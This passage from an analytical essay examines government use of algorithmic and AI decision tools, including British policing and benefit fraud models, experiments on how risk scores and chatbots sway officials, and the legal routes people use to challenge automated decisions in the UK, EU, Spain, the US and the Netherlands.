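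British police have done much the same, with more encouragement from the national government. Kent Police dropped PredPol in 2018 after struggling to show that the software reduced crime. London's Metropolitan Police scored people on its Gangs Violence Matrix, conceded in 2022 that it had run the database unlawfully, and closed it in 2024. It then introduced a new tool to assess who might commit violence. In *Automated Racism* (2025), Amnesty International UK reported that 32 forces had used tools to forecast crime by place and 11 had used tools to predict individuals' behaviour.

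The government still announced a plan in August 2025 for a detailed crime-prediction map of England and Wales by 2030, and in January 2026 it promised more than £115 million over three years for AI in policing. Ministers presented these plans publicly, so opponents can at least dispute them. But someone would also have to choose which crimes the map predicts, and that choice could receive much less attention than the budget.

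### Britain's benefit models

The Department for Work and Pensions' housing benefit model looks for claims that may be wrong because of fraud or error. Two-thirds of the claims it referred as high-risk turned out to be legitimate. In a pilot, 64 per cent of referrals had led to a correction, nearly twice the later rate. Hatipoğlu puts the number of claims flagged at about 200,000. But the Guardian, using figures from freedom of information requests by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, reported in June 2024 that the model had wrongly flagged more than 200,000 people over three years, which would mean about 300,000 referrals altogether.

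If one claim in ten contains an error, a model that is right in about one referral out of three finds errors at more than three times the rate of random checks. Whether that is good enough depends on how a review affects an honest claimant, as does the choice between a strict and a loose threshold. The model's target also does not distinguish fraud from innocent mistakes.

The department tests its models with what it calls fairness analyses, which compare how often a model refers people from different groups with how often the reviews find something wrong. For example, a model might refer 1,000 claimants over 60 and 1,000 younger ones, and reviewers might find errors in 200 of the older group's claims and 400 of the younger group's. Then 800 older people would have gone through a needless review, compared with 600 younger ones. That would suggest the model treats age as a stronger sign of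 error than it is.

The best-known result concerns a different model, which checks requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. An analysis from February 2024 found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" by age, disability, marital status and nationality. It did not test for race, sex or religion. The department said it had no immediate concerns about discrimination, partly because officials make the final decision. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis that year, but the department had blacked out which age groups and nationalities the model was more likely to refer wrongly. It argued that fraudsters could use the information. The redactions make it much harder for people in those groups to complain.

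The department kept using both models after these disclosures. In November 2026 it was also live-testing a Universal Credit model. A test is probably the best time to argue about a model's target, because the department has not yet promised the treasury any savings from the model. But critics would need to know the planned threshold, the expected number of false positives and, for comparison, the results of checking a random sample of claims.

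Parliament has argued at length about other parts of the fight against benefit fraud. The department needed a new law to have banks look for signs that customers were breaking benefit rules, and members debated the bill for much of 2025 before passing it. But a new target or threshold for a model usually needs no legislation. Hatipoğlu argues that such models move political choices elsewhere without removing them, and in Britain those choices have often moved from Parliament to the department. In France, campaigners have challenged a similar benefit score in court.

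### Disputes that never began

These studies measure outcomes such as audits, arrests and corrected claims, but they are much worse at detecting objections that people never voiced. When a taxpayer doesn't reply to a letter from the IRS, the file shows a rejected claim, whether the taxpayer cheated, moved house or didn't understand the letter. Someone who then stops claiming the credit, though still entitled to it, no longer appears in audit records. A housing benefit claimant who proves that the claim was correct may have no decision to appeal, even after months of worry, so there is no case for a court to hear.

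Researchers could look for some of these missing disputes by telephoning people who didn't respond, or by comparing later claims by people the agency investigated with those by similar people it left alone. They could also ask former caseworkers what they used to report to their managers and whether anyone reports it now. None of the studies here measured political dispute before and after an agency adopted software, so they can't show whether it has increased or decreased.

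The systems studied are also far from a random sample. Elzayn and colleagues could study the IRS because it gave them confidential data, and economists at the IRS and the Treasury worked on the project. Other agencies may have refused similar requests, perhaps because they feared the findings. A system with no published evaluation may be harmless, or its owners may have kept researchers out.

### Why some agencies changed course

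The cases suggest some reasons why exposure leads to change. The IRS acted within eight months, much faster than the benefit agencies in Australia and the Netherlands. The researchers measured the disparity with the agency's own data, so its leaders could hardly dispute it. They also showed that using another target would find more unpaid tax, so even people who cared only about revenue had a reason to change. And the IRS could begin by sending fewer letters, which required no new technology.

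Chicago's and Los Angeles's police could also easily stop using their lists of people. Neither force had good evidence that its list reduced violence, and both had inspectors general who could get the records and publish criticism. Britain's benefits department had more to lose by stopping, because its models do find some overpayments and ministers had promised to cut fraud. The people it wrongly reviewed were scattered across the country, and the department could answer each complaint by confirming that the benefit claim was correct.

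Abandoning software does not always reopen the question the software had settled. The police in Los Angeles stopped using two programmes but kept using crime data to direct patrols, and London's police replaced one way of scoring people with another. Amsterdam, by contrast, tested a welfare model in public before deciding against it. The IRS falls in between, because it greatly reduced one kind of audit without committing to pursue all underreported tax equally. As its staff shrinks, it could quietly go back to auditing more people who claim the credit, and critics would need another study to prove it.

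## Experiments and surveys on officials and citizens

The studies of tax and police systems compared what different systems did, but they could not show how the same official would have decided a case without a score. In an experiment, researchers can give two groups the same file and include the score for only one. They usually have to rely on volunteers and hypothetical decisions, though a few recent studies involve real officials.

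### Risk scores and the weight people give to risk

A judge deciding whether to jail a defendant before trial has to estimate the risk that the defendant will flee or commit a crime, and weigh that risk against the defendant's liberty and the harm that weeks in jail would do to the defendant's job and family. Supporters of risk scores expect the scores to improve the estimate and leave the weighing to the judge. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether that happens.

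The analysis covered 2,140 Americans recruited online. Roughly half dealt with bail cases, and the rest with applications for government home improvement loans, where helping poor households competes with getting the money back. The profiles of defendants and loan applicants came from real records. Some participants also saw a machine-learned estimate of the chance that a defendant would miss trial or be arrested again, or that a borrower would default. This score did not recommend a decision.

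A score can change decisions by changing people's estimates of risk, or by changing how much risk they will accept. To tell these apart, Green and Chen needed to know how risky participants thought each defendant or borrower was, but asking would have made them think harder about risk. So they had a quarter of the participants only estimate risks and the others only make decisions. They then used the average estimate for each case as a stand-in for what the decision-makers believed.

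In the loans experiment, seeing the score lowered people's average estimate of the risk of default from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent and made the estimates more accurate. They did not approve more applicants, although their much lower estimates should have led them to. They rejected 23.1 per cent with the score and 22.1 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Green and Chen fitted a curve to the decisions of each group. If *r* is the perceived risk in tens of percentage points, the curves are:

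- Without the score: log-odds of rejection = −4.15 + 0.60*r*
- With the score: log-odds of rejection = −3.41 + 0.65*r*

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of rejection to the chance of approval. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30 per cent, *r* is 3, which gives an 8.7 per cent chance of rejection without the score and 18.8 per cent with it. People who saw the score treated this applicant about as harshly as people who didn't see it treated someone with a 45 per cent risk. In a simulation, better estimates alone would have cut rejections to 14.9 per cent, but the change in how people weighed risk pushed them back up to 23.2 per cent.

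The bail results were more mixed. The score made participants more lenient towards defendants they thought safe and harsher towards those they thought dangerous. It lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points at a perceived risk of 30 per cent and raised it by 8.7 points at 60 per cent. Overall, detention fell from 44.5 to 42.1 per cent, but white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. In the simulation, the change in how participants weighed risk increased the racial gap by 1.9 points.

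Green and Chen's results suggest that a score could change how officials at a benefit agency weigh missed overpayments against needless investigations (the *w* of the earlier example), even if the minister left the threshold alone. The participants didn't seem to notice the change. Those who saw the score gave risk more weight but expressed less support for basing decisions on it. If a manager or a parliamentary committee asked staff whether the software had changed their priorities, the staff could therefore answer sincerely but be wrong.

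The participants were volunteers who spent about 19 minutes on the task, and their decisions sent no one to jail. Green and Chen cite research in which judges showed many of the same biases as other people. In one earlier experiment, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions, and a risk score made them more likely to imprison poorer defendants and less likely to imprison richer ones.

The loans result also has a simpler possible explanation. Each participant saw 30 applicants and rejected about seven, with or without the score. Perhaps many people felt that seven was a reasonable number to reject, however risky the applicants were. Even so, a government that bought the score to help it lend to more poor households would not have achieved that goal.

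### What a recommendation did to real judges

Many systems recommend a decision as well as producing a score. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges in Kentucky, who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. The judges were deciding real cases and were free to ignore the recommendations.

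Albright thinks the recommendations may have worked by making mistakes less damaging to judges. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a robbery, but nobody finds out when a judge detains someone who would have come back for trial. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*, this imbalance may push decision-makers to be harsher. If the system recommended release, a judge who releases the wrong person can at least say that they followed its advice.

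In Kentucky, software made decisions more lenient, while in Green and Chen's loans experiment it made people more cautious. Neither effect seems inherent to prediction. Someone must decide which levels of risk lead to a recommendation for release, and judges partly follow that choice. Whoever sets the cut-off therefore gains influence over judges who formally decide each case independently.

### Dutch civil servants and algorithmic advice

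Human review depends on officials noticing when software is wrong. The International AI Safety Report (2026) describes automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. It cites evidence of this bias in medical diagnosis and other work, but adds that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are held accountable for the result.

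In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for the bias in public administration. In their Dutch experiments, participants made decisions about teachers after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert.

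In the first experiment, with 605 people, and the second, with 904, participants did not follow the algorithm's advice more than the expert's. In the second, participants were also more inclined to follow a prediction that a teacher would perform poorly when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from software or from a person.

In the third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc again found no special deference to the algorithm, but this time they did not find the selective pattern either. They suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and biased algorithms.

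If so, political dispute had changed how officials read advice, without any new rule requiring it. But the experiment can't establish this because it had no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal. Civil servants may differ from the public in other ways, or may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. The second experiment's result could also be due to chance.

The lack of special deference to software is only partly reassuring, because people can follow an algorithm and an expert equally and still follow both too readily. Offices that take advice from the same software will also tend to make the same mistakes.

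### Language models in benefit offices

The American and Dutch experiments used predictions. Two studies published in March 2026 tested newer systems, which write text, with people who do benefit work.

Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, built a tool for officials who decide unemployment claims and tested it with eight of them in Colorado. When a worker has quit a job, the official often needs to ask the worker or the employer for more details, and the tool suggests topics and drafts the questions. The officials handled old claims, alternating between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, and produced 788 drafts. Reviewers from the agency then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

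All eight officials called the tool useful, but it saved an average of only four seconds per claim and did not noticeably improve the drafts. When officials asked follow-up questions, they asked an average of 4.3 with the tool and 3.8 without it. The tool seemed to help two officials most, and both said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers rated the drafts these two wrote without the tool well below their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used it.

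The model was small, partly because claimants' data could not leave the agency's own computers, so a present-day model might well save more time. The narrower gap between officials may be the more lasting result, and claimants benefit if the outcome depends less on which official handles the file. But the researchers trained the question-writing model on the work of officials whom managers considered among the most experienced, so every official starts from that group's sense of what to ask. If a care worker who quit mentions in passing that the night shift was understaffed, for example, whether the agency asks about safety can decide the claim. If the model rarely raises such topics, claimants across the state will be less likely to have them considered, although every official can still edit the draft, and all eight said they found it important to do so.

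In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps but do not decide claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. Most caseworkers also saw suggested answers from what looked like a chatbot. The researchers had prepared both right and wrong suggestions so that they could set the chatbot's accuracy between 53 and 100 per cent.

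Caseworkers answered 49 per cent of the questions correctly without suggestions, and 76 per cent with suggestions from a chatbot that was at least 96 per cent accurate. But on questions that about three-quarters of caseworkers could answer unaided, a wrong suggestion cut the share of correct answers by about two-thirds.

Caseworkers could also barely judge how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its actual and perceived accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They said they followed about 70 per cent of its suggestions, and agreement did not differ significantly between more and less accurate chatbots.

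Officials who overrule software can warn their managers where it fails, but only if they can tell its wrong decisions from its right ones. Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers overrule 30 per cent of them without being able to tell which are wrong. They will overrule about 30 wrong decisions and 270 right ones. A manager who studies the overruled files will find that the software was wrong in about one in ten, the same rate as across all its decisions, and so will learn nothing about where it fails, even though reviewers overrule it often.

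That is an extreme case, and reviewers who specialise in one programme should do better than people who cover a dozen. Both studies also concern how well staff apply existing rules. Neither tested whether a caseworker who uses such a tool still notices when a correctly applied rule is hurting people, or tells anyone. Robodebt's staff did notice harm and report it, so an experiment would also need to measure how superiors respond to such reports.

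### How people react to descriptions of government AI

The best direct evidence on citizens comes from Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). They treat the use of AI as delegation, in which someone hands a task to an agent they cannot fully supervise. They expected people to worry that nobody can assess how the AI decides, that the state comes to depend on it, and that people cannot challenge its decisions.

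The analysis covers 1,198 people in the United Kingdom, recruited through an online panel and chosen to resemble the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each person read three short descriptions, about tax returns, welfare applications and bail. For each topic, they read one of five versions, chosen at random. One version described officials doing the work by hand. Another described AI doing it faster and more cheaply. The other three repeated those benefits and added a paragraph about one of the expected problems.

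After each description, people rated statements about trust in government and loss of control, such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government". The figures below are averages on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers mean a stronger feeling of lost control.

| Description | Perceived loss of control |
|---|---|
| Officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | 4.50 |
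| AI with benefits, but decisions are hard to challenge | 5.36 |
| AI with benefits, but the state depends on it | 5.43 |
| AI with benefits, but nobody can assess how it decides | 5.43 |

Reading about the benefits alone raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also made people feel somewhat less in control. Both effects appeared in all three policy areas. When a description included one of the problems, trust was lower than in the version with human officials, and 66 to 71 per cent of people wanted the state to use less AI.

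Wuttke and colleagues warn of "failure by success", in which governments win support with early gains in efficiency, use AI more widely, and then lose legitimacy as the public learns what it has given up. The results fit this account, but the experiment could not test its timing because each participant responded to three texts in one sitting of about six and a half minutes.

The large effects are also less surprising because the descriptions stated the risks outright. In the tax version about challenging decisions, staff cuts have left so few officials that most AI decisions go through without review. The AI also handles the first round of objections, and citizens have to sue before a human looks at their case. Participants read that the human official was a "mere rubber stamp" and the result a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". If they then reported a loss of control, that shows at least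 that they understood the description. The experiment measures how people would feel if they knew a tax office worked this way, not whether real offices do or how many people would find out.

The experiment also lacks a version in which a human tax office makes decisions that are hard to challenge. Participants read only that the human office is slow and sometimes careless. But a human office could also rubber-stamp its files, have the same overworked team hear the objections and leave people to sue. Without that version, nobody can tell how much of the rise from 4.14 to 5.36 comes from AI and how much from reading about an agency that won't listen.

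The description of benefits alone avoids this problem because it mentions no risks, and people who read it still felt less in control. This smaller effect, 0.36 points, is probably more informative. The rise in trust needs more caution because one of the two trust statements was that the government can "make quick and good decisions", and people had just read that AI made decisions quicker.

Studies like this also depend on what people imagine, as the researchers acknowledge. Most respondents were probably picturing a tax office they seldom deal with. People who depend on an agency may start from a lower opinion of its staff. In *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), food stamp applicants complained that the agency did not explain its decisions and that caseworkers interpreted the same policy differently. They had not experienced anything better, but they hoped language models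 would give them explanations that fit their circumstances and make caseworkers more consistent. Their complaints suggest that people who get different answers from different caseworkers may not feel they control human decisions.

### Whether treatment by an agency changes later political activity

Feelings matter more for political dispute if they change what people do. Older research on welfare and policing suggests that people draw conclusions about government in general from the agency they know best.

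In *Lessons of Welfare* (1999), the political scientist Joe Soss compared two American programmes. Aid to Families with Dependent Children mostly supported poor single mothers, whose caseworkers had a lot of power over them and regularly called them in for reviews. Social Security Disability Insurance paid people who could no longer work, and mostly left them alone once it accepted their claim. Soss interviewed about 50 recipients and used national survey data.

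Mothers receiving family aid tended to learn that speaking up was pointless or risky, and many applied the same lesson to government as a whole. Disability recipients more often found that the agency responded when they contacted it, and they were more confident that government would listen. In the survey data, recipients of family aid were less likely to vote than otherwise similar people, while disability recipients were not. Mothers who also took part in Head Start, a preschool programme that gives parents a say in how it runs, were more positive about getting involved in politics.

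The two groups differed in age, work history and other ways besides their treatment, and statistical controls may not remove all of the effects. Still, Soss's findings complicate the fear of automation, because the more discouraging programme involved more human contact and discretion than the better one, which was fairly impersonal. If software made benefits predictable and left honest claimants alone, it might encourage people politically. A fraud score that repeatedly led to stopped payments and requests for bank statements would be much more like the reviews the mothers disliked.

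Vesla Weaver and Amy Lerman found a similar pattern in criminal justice. In *Political Consequences of the Carceral State* (2010), they used large surveys to show that people who had dealings with the system voted less and trusted government less, after allowing for differences in income and criminal behaviour. Their book *Arresting Citizenship* (2014) extends the argument to people who had been stopped or arrested but never convicted.

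People who get arrested might have voted less anyway, for reasons surveys don't record. Ariel White's *Misdemeanor Disenfranchisement?* (2019) avoids much of this problem by studying a Texas county that assigns minor cases to courtrooms at random. Some courtrooms jail more people than others, so chance partly decides who goes to jail. The study found that even a short jail sentence made people less likely to vote in the next election, with the clearest effect among Black defendants.

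Contact with the state does not always silence people. Lerman and Weaver's *Staying out of Sight?* (2014) compared police stops in New York neighbourhoods with calls to 311, the city's line for reporting problems and requesting services. Residents called more in neighbourhoods with more stops, but less where more of the stops involved searches or force, especially without an arrest. How police treated people seems to have mattered more than how often they stopped them.

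All of this research predates current AI, and a police search is very different from a letter from a benefit agency. An automated letter is less frightening, but it may be harder to blame anyone for it. None of the experiments with scores or chatbots followed people after a real automated decision to see whether they voted, complained or joined a campaign. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, list citizens' responses to algorithmic decisions among the themes researchers should study.

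### Measuring the means of control

Wuttke and colleagues measured whether people feel less in control, but weakened political dispute, as defined at the start, depends mostly on whether people have fewer means of control. One can happen without the other. A claimant might feel well treated by a patient, articulate chatbot that never passes an objection to anyone who could act on it. Someone else might dislike the idea of software deciding their claim, even though the agency publishes its threshold and hears appeals within a week.

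Researchers could track objections instead of opinions. An agency that plans to introduce software in 60 offices could roll it out in random order over three years. Researchers would record whether each objection from claimants or staff concerned the facts, the rule or the aim. They would also record whether it reached someone with the power to change what was objected to, whether that person gave reasons, and whether anything changed.

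The researchers would also need to check a random sample of decisions by hand, to allow for any fall in mistakes. Suppose they found the following, counting only objections that arose from wrong decisions:

| | Offices without the software | Offices with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | 400 |
| Objections to them | 200 | 80 |
| Objections that reach someone who can change the rule | 40 | 4 |

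Objections and mistakes have both fallen by 60 per cent, and one in five wrong decisions still leads to an objection, so the agency could fairly claim an improvement on those figures. But the share of objections that reach someone who can change the rule has fallen from one in five to one in 20. This fall would probably not show up in a survey of satisfied claimants or in the appeal statistics.

Indiana unintentionally ran something close to such a trial from 2007, when it began moving welfare cases from local caseworkers to a partly automated system of call centres and online forms, one group of counties at a time. It stopped after about two-thirds of the counties and cancelled the contract for the system in 2009 after widespread complaints. In *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (2023), Derek Wu and Bruce Meyer used the staggered start to estimate that food stamp enrolment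 fell by 15 per cent within a year of automation. They did not study politics, but researchers could compare voter turnout or letters to legislators across the same counties, if the records survive.

Even a good trial of this kind could underestimate the damage. While half the offices still have caseworkers, their objections can get a bad rule changed for everyone, including claimants in the automated offices. Once every office is automated, those objections stop, and comparisons between offices will not have measured the effect of losing them. Researchers would do better to compare whole states or cities that set their own rules, and to keep collecting data for several years after the last caseworker has left.

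## Legal ways for a person to challenge an automated decision

A cleaner whose payment stopped because of an old address can object in several legal ways, but most lead to someone who can change only that cleaner's file. An agency reviewer or a tribunal can restore the payment. A court can sometimes strike down the rule that stopped it, usually after a campaign group or law centre has taken up the case. Courts rarely decide whether the agency should look for overpayments at all, because they leave such aims to elected politicians.

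| Route | What the claimant can get | What it usually changes |
|---|---|---|
| Review by the agency, then a tribunal appeal | A new decision | The facts in one file |
| Data protection rights | An explanation, an official's attention, sometimes a new decision | The facts, occasionally the rule |
| A request for source code or other records | The rule in writing | Nothing directly, but critics can then attack the rule |
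| Court review of how the agency decided | An order to decide again | One decision, or the rule behind many |
| A human rights or discrimination claim against the scheme | An order to stop or change it | The rule, very rarely the aim |

### Getting one decision changed

In Britain, the cleaner would first ask the benefits department to reconsider, normally within a month. If that failed, the cleaner could appeal to an independent tribunal, which looks at the evidence afresh and can substitute its own decision. How the software works barely matters at this stage, because the tribunal needs to know when the former partner moved out, and a tenancy agreement dated March may be enough to settle that.

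The cleaner may have to wait for that chance. Under British law, a claimant can appeal against the final decision on a claim, but not against the suspension of payments while officials make enquiries. Someone who can't pay the rent in the meantime would have to challenge the suspension in the High Court, which is hard without a lawyer.

Most people never appeal. Claimants take fewer than one in ten first decisions on Personal Independence Payment, Britain's main disability benefit for people of working age, to a tribunal. They win well over half of the appeals that reach a hearing. Officials make these decisions, so the figures are little guide to how software performs, but they suggest how many errors an appeal system can miss. If 100 people receive a decision, eight appeal and five win, then at least five decisions needed changing, and the tribunal has not reviewed the 92 that nobody appealed.

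Few people who appeal have a lawyer. In 2013 the government removed most benefit cases from legal aid in England and Wales, and the number it paid for fell by about 99 per cent within a few years. Charities and advice centres help some of those without a lawyer. Comparable figures do not seem to exist for people who use data protection rights against a public agency.

French claimants have similar trouble. *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), a report by the Défenseur des droits, the national rights ombudsman, criticises notices that give too few reasons for a decision and are imprecise about how and by when to appeal. It also finds that claimants' comments have limited influence on the committees that consider fraud and penalties. A finding of fraud lets the agency go back further than the usual two years, add a penalty and refuse to write off the debt. The ombudsman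 thinks the stigma of a possible accusation may put some people off claiming. About 34 per cent of people entitled to France's minimum income benefit don't claim it, though there are other reasons for that too. Espace de droits, a site backed by French charities, offers tools for writing appeals and requesting explanations or data.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), it applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit clearly meets the last condition. A decision still counts as "solely" automated if an official approves every score without looking at the file, because European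 data protection authorities require more than token human involvement.

An agency can still automate such a decision if a contract requires it, the person explicitly consents or a law authorises it. A benefit agency will usually have to rely on a law, which must include safeguards for the people affected. So the cleaner could argue that parliament never authorised the automated decision, which is an objection to the rule rather than to its use in one case. If the cleaner were right, the government would have to change the process or bring a bill to parliament, which Australia's government avoided doing with Robodebt.

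On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the company gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. The lender could not explain the calculation because it had never seen it. A public agency might use the same defence, arguing that its software only calculates a score.

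The same reasoning could cover a fraud score that officials nearly always follow. But the applicant in the SCHUFA case was refused a loan, while many benefit scores lead only to an investigation. It is less clear that being chosen for an investigation affects someone enough for that reasoning to apply.

A second case established what kind of explanation people can demand. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough. The court suggested that telling people how different data would have changed the result might help. The cleaner's agency, for example, could disclose that the same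 claim with regular working hours would have scored below the threshold.

The company had also relied on trade secrecy. Under the ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

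For a claimant in an EU country, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The cleaner asks the agency for their personal data, whether it made an automated decision, and how it reached the result. The agency normally has a month to answer.
2. If software alone stopped the payment, the cleaner asks for an official to look at the case, explains about the former partner and contests the decision. The exact rights depend on the law that authorises the automation.
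3. If the agency refuses or gives a vague answer, the cleaner complains to the data protection authority or goes to court.
4. The cleaner separately appeals against the benefit decision before the deadline, because a data request doesn't usually stop the clock.

The last step is easy to miss. Someone could spend months getting an excellent explanation of the score and still lose the right to have the payment restored.

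Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when software didn't make the decision alone. It covers harmful decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that public bodies use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The organisation must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the Act's definition of AI excludes many programs that follow fixed rules, so it probably wouldn't have covered Robodebt. A score used only to select claims for investigation might also fall outside the Act's list of high-risk uses, depending on how courts interpret that list.

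Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the EU's legislators agreed to postpone the chapter that defines high-risk systems and sets most of the duties for them. For uses such as benefits, the new date is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so a lawyer could argue that the right already exists, but claimants may struggle to use it before the definition applies. Even after that, Article 86 only gives the cleaner an explanation, and they would need another route to change the decision.

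### When an official signs in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened the rule on automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, authorities have been able to make most significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits on sensitive data such as health records. Article 22C of the UK's version sets out the safeguards, as Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*. A person affected by a decision has the right to receive information about it, make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

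These rights don't apply to a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI strongly influenced it. This has some logic, since an official who properly considers a file can already listen to the claimant and change the outcome. But it also means, oddly, that a benefits department must provide the Article 22C safeguards if software alone stops the cleaner's payment and none of them if an official considers the score first.

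The Department for Work and Pensions already defends its model for benefit advances by saying that officials make the final decisions. Experiments with caseworkers suggest that even a conscientious official may be unable to tell when software is wrong. A claimant would also struggle to argue that the official's involvement was not meaningful, because only the department knows how long the official spent on the file and how often officials overrule the score. That argument would be even harder to make if an AI agent read the bank statements and gave the official a summary to sign.

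British public law offers another argument. In 1976 the council in Tameside, near Manchester, had an approved plan to replace its selective grammar schools. After a local election, the new council decided to keep them. The education secretary thought the council couldn't select pupils in time, partly because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and ordered it to carry out the old plan. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had never found out whether the council could manage without the teachers' help. The ruling let the council pursue the policy on which it had just won an election.

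Huq argues that this duty to inquire should extend to AI when it materially influences an official's decision. An official would need the facts of the case and a reasonable basis for trusting the system. In the cleaner's case, a court could ask whether the department had decided that the circumstances justified stopping the payment, or only that the score exceeded the threshold. It could also ask whether anyone had checked how often the model is wrong about people with irregular hours.

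The duty is fairly weak, however. In a later case about where to rebury King Richard III, the High Court held that authorities may largely decide for themselves how much to find out. Judges will step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. A department that had tested its model, even with disappointing results, might easily meet that standard. The legal scholar Paul Craig therefore favours closer scrutiny where AI contributes a lot to a decision. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because a department that relies heavily on a system has more need to know whether it works.

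To use this argument, the cleaner would have to seek judicial review, where the High Court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. Claimants must act promptly, within three months at most, and need a judge's permission to proceed. If the cleaner won, the court would normally cancel the decision and let the department make it again. The department might then do proper tests and stop the same payment. But evidence about the model's errors would be relevant to every claim it had scored, so the win could also help people who never went to court.

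### Getting hold of the rule

People need to know what a rule is before they can challenge it. In Spain, a program called BOSCO applies fixed rules to decide who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. The transparency foundation Civio thought the program was rejecting people who met the legal conditions and asked for its source code in 2018, but the government refused.

The lower courts sided with the government. The Tribunal Supremo's *ATS 14188/2024* (2024), an order in the case from Spain's Supreme Court, summarises the reasoning of the court below, which thought that publishing the code would make any security weakness more serious and that keeping it hidden protected the program from attackers who might study it. But on 11 September 2025, the Supreme Court ordered the government to provide the code (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025). According to Civio (2025),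 the court rejected the idea that national security or intellectual property could absolutely limit the right to public information. It also treated access to such information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against public bodies, not just a principle those bodies ought to follow.

Nobody's electricity bill changed as a direct result, but with the code, Civio could compare each step of the program with the law, and anyone who had been refused could look for the error. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) uses the case to argue that governments should hold their algorithms to the same standards of openness as regulations, because both determine decisions in advance. This argument is most convincing for a program like BOSCO, which contains a version of the law. The code of a machine-learned system means little without the learned weights, and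 even the weights don't show why officials chose its target.

A case in Idaho shows what people can find once a court makes an agency explain its decisions. The state pays for care that lets adults with developmental disabilities live at home. Around 2011, it began setting each person's budget with a new formula, fitted statistically to past data, and many budgets fell sharply. The state didn't explain why in its letters. When families asked, it refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret.

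With help from the American Civil Liberties Union, the families sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which became a class action for about 4,000 people. Once the families' experts could examine the formula, they found that its developers had thrown out about two-thirds of the original records because of errors and gaps. In 2016 a federal judge ruled that the budget tool was so unreliable that it violated "due process", the US constitution's requirement that a state follow a fair procedure before taking away a benefit to which someone is entitled. A settlement the next year required the state to develop a new method and explain people's budgets to them. Years later, the state was still working on the replacement.

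A single family could have appealed and won a bigger budget, whereas the class action got rid of the formula for everyone. But the judge did not decide how much Idaho should spend on care, so a reliable formula could have produced equally small budgets.

### The Dutch ruling on SyRI

SyRI, a Dutch fraud detection system, combined data from many public bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. Civil liberties groups, a trade union federation and two writers challenged the law behind it. Dutch law lets organisations sue in the public interest, so these groups could challenge the system as a whole without finding a person it had wrongly flagged.

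On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI, a government system for detecting fraud, violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had kept the risk model secret and said that it did not learn by itself, but the judges had no way to check this. The government also did not have to tell people that SyRI had flagged them. They could ask to see the register of risk reports, but someone who suspected nothing had little reason to ask. The court concluded that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting people's privacy, because the system was too hard to understand and check.

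The government did not appeal, and it stopped using SyRI. But the judges had accepted that fighting fraud is an important aim and that the state may use new technology to do so. The government soon proposed another law, which critics called "Super SyRI", to let public bodies pool data against fraud and organised crime. Parliament took four years to pass it, and it came into force in 2025. It has more safeguards, and its opponents had a proper chance to argue against it before it passed.

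### The French benefit score before the Conseil d'État

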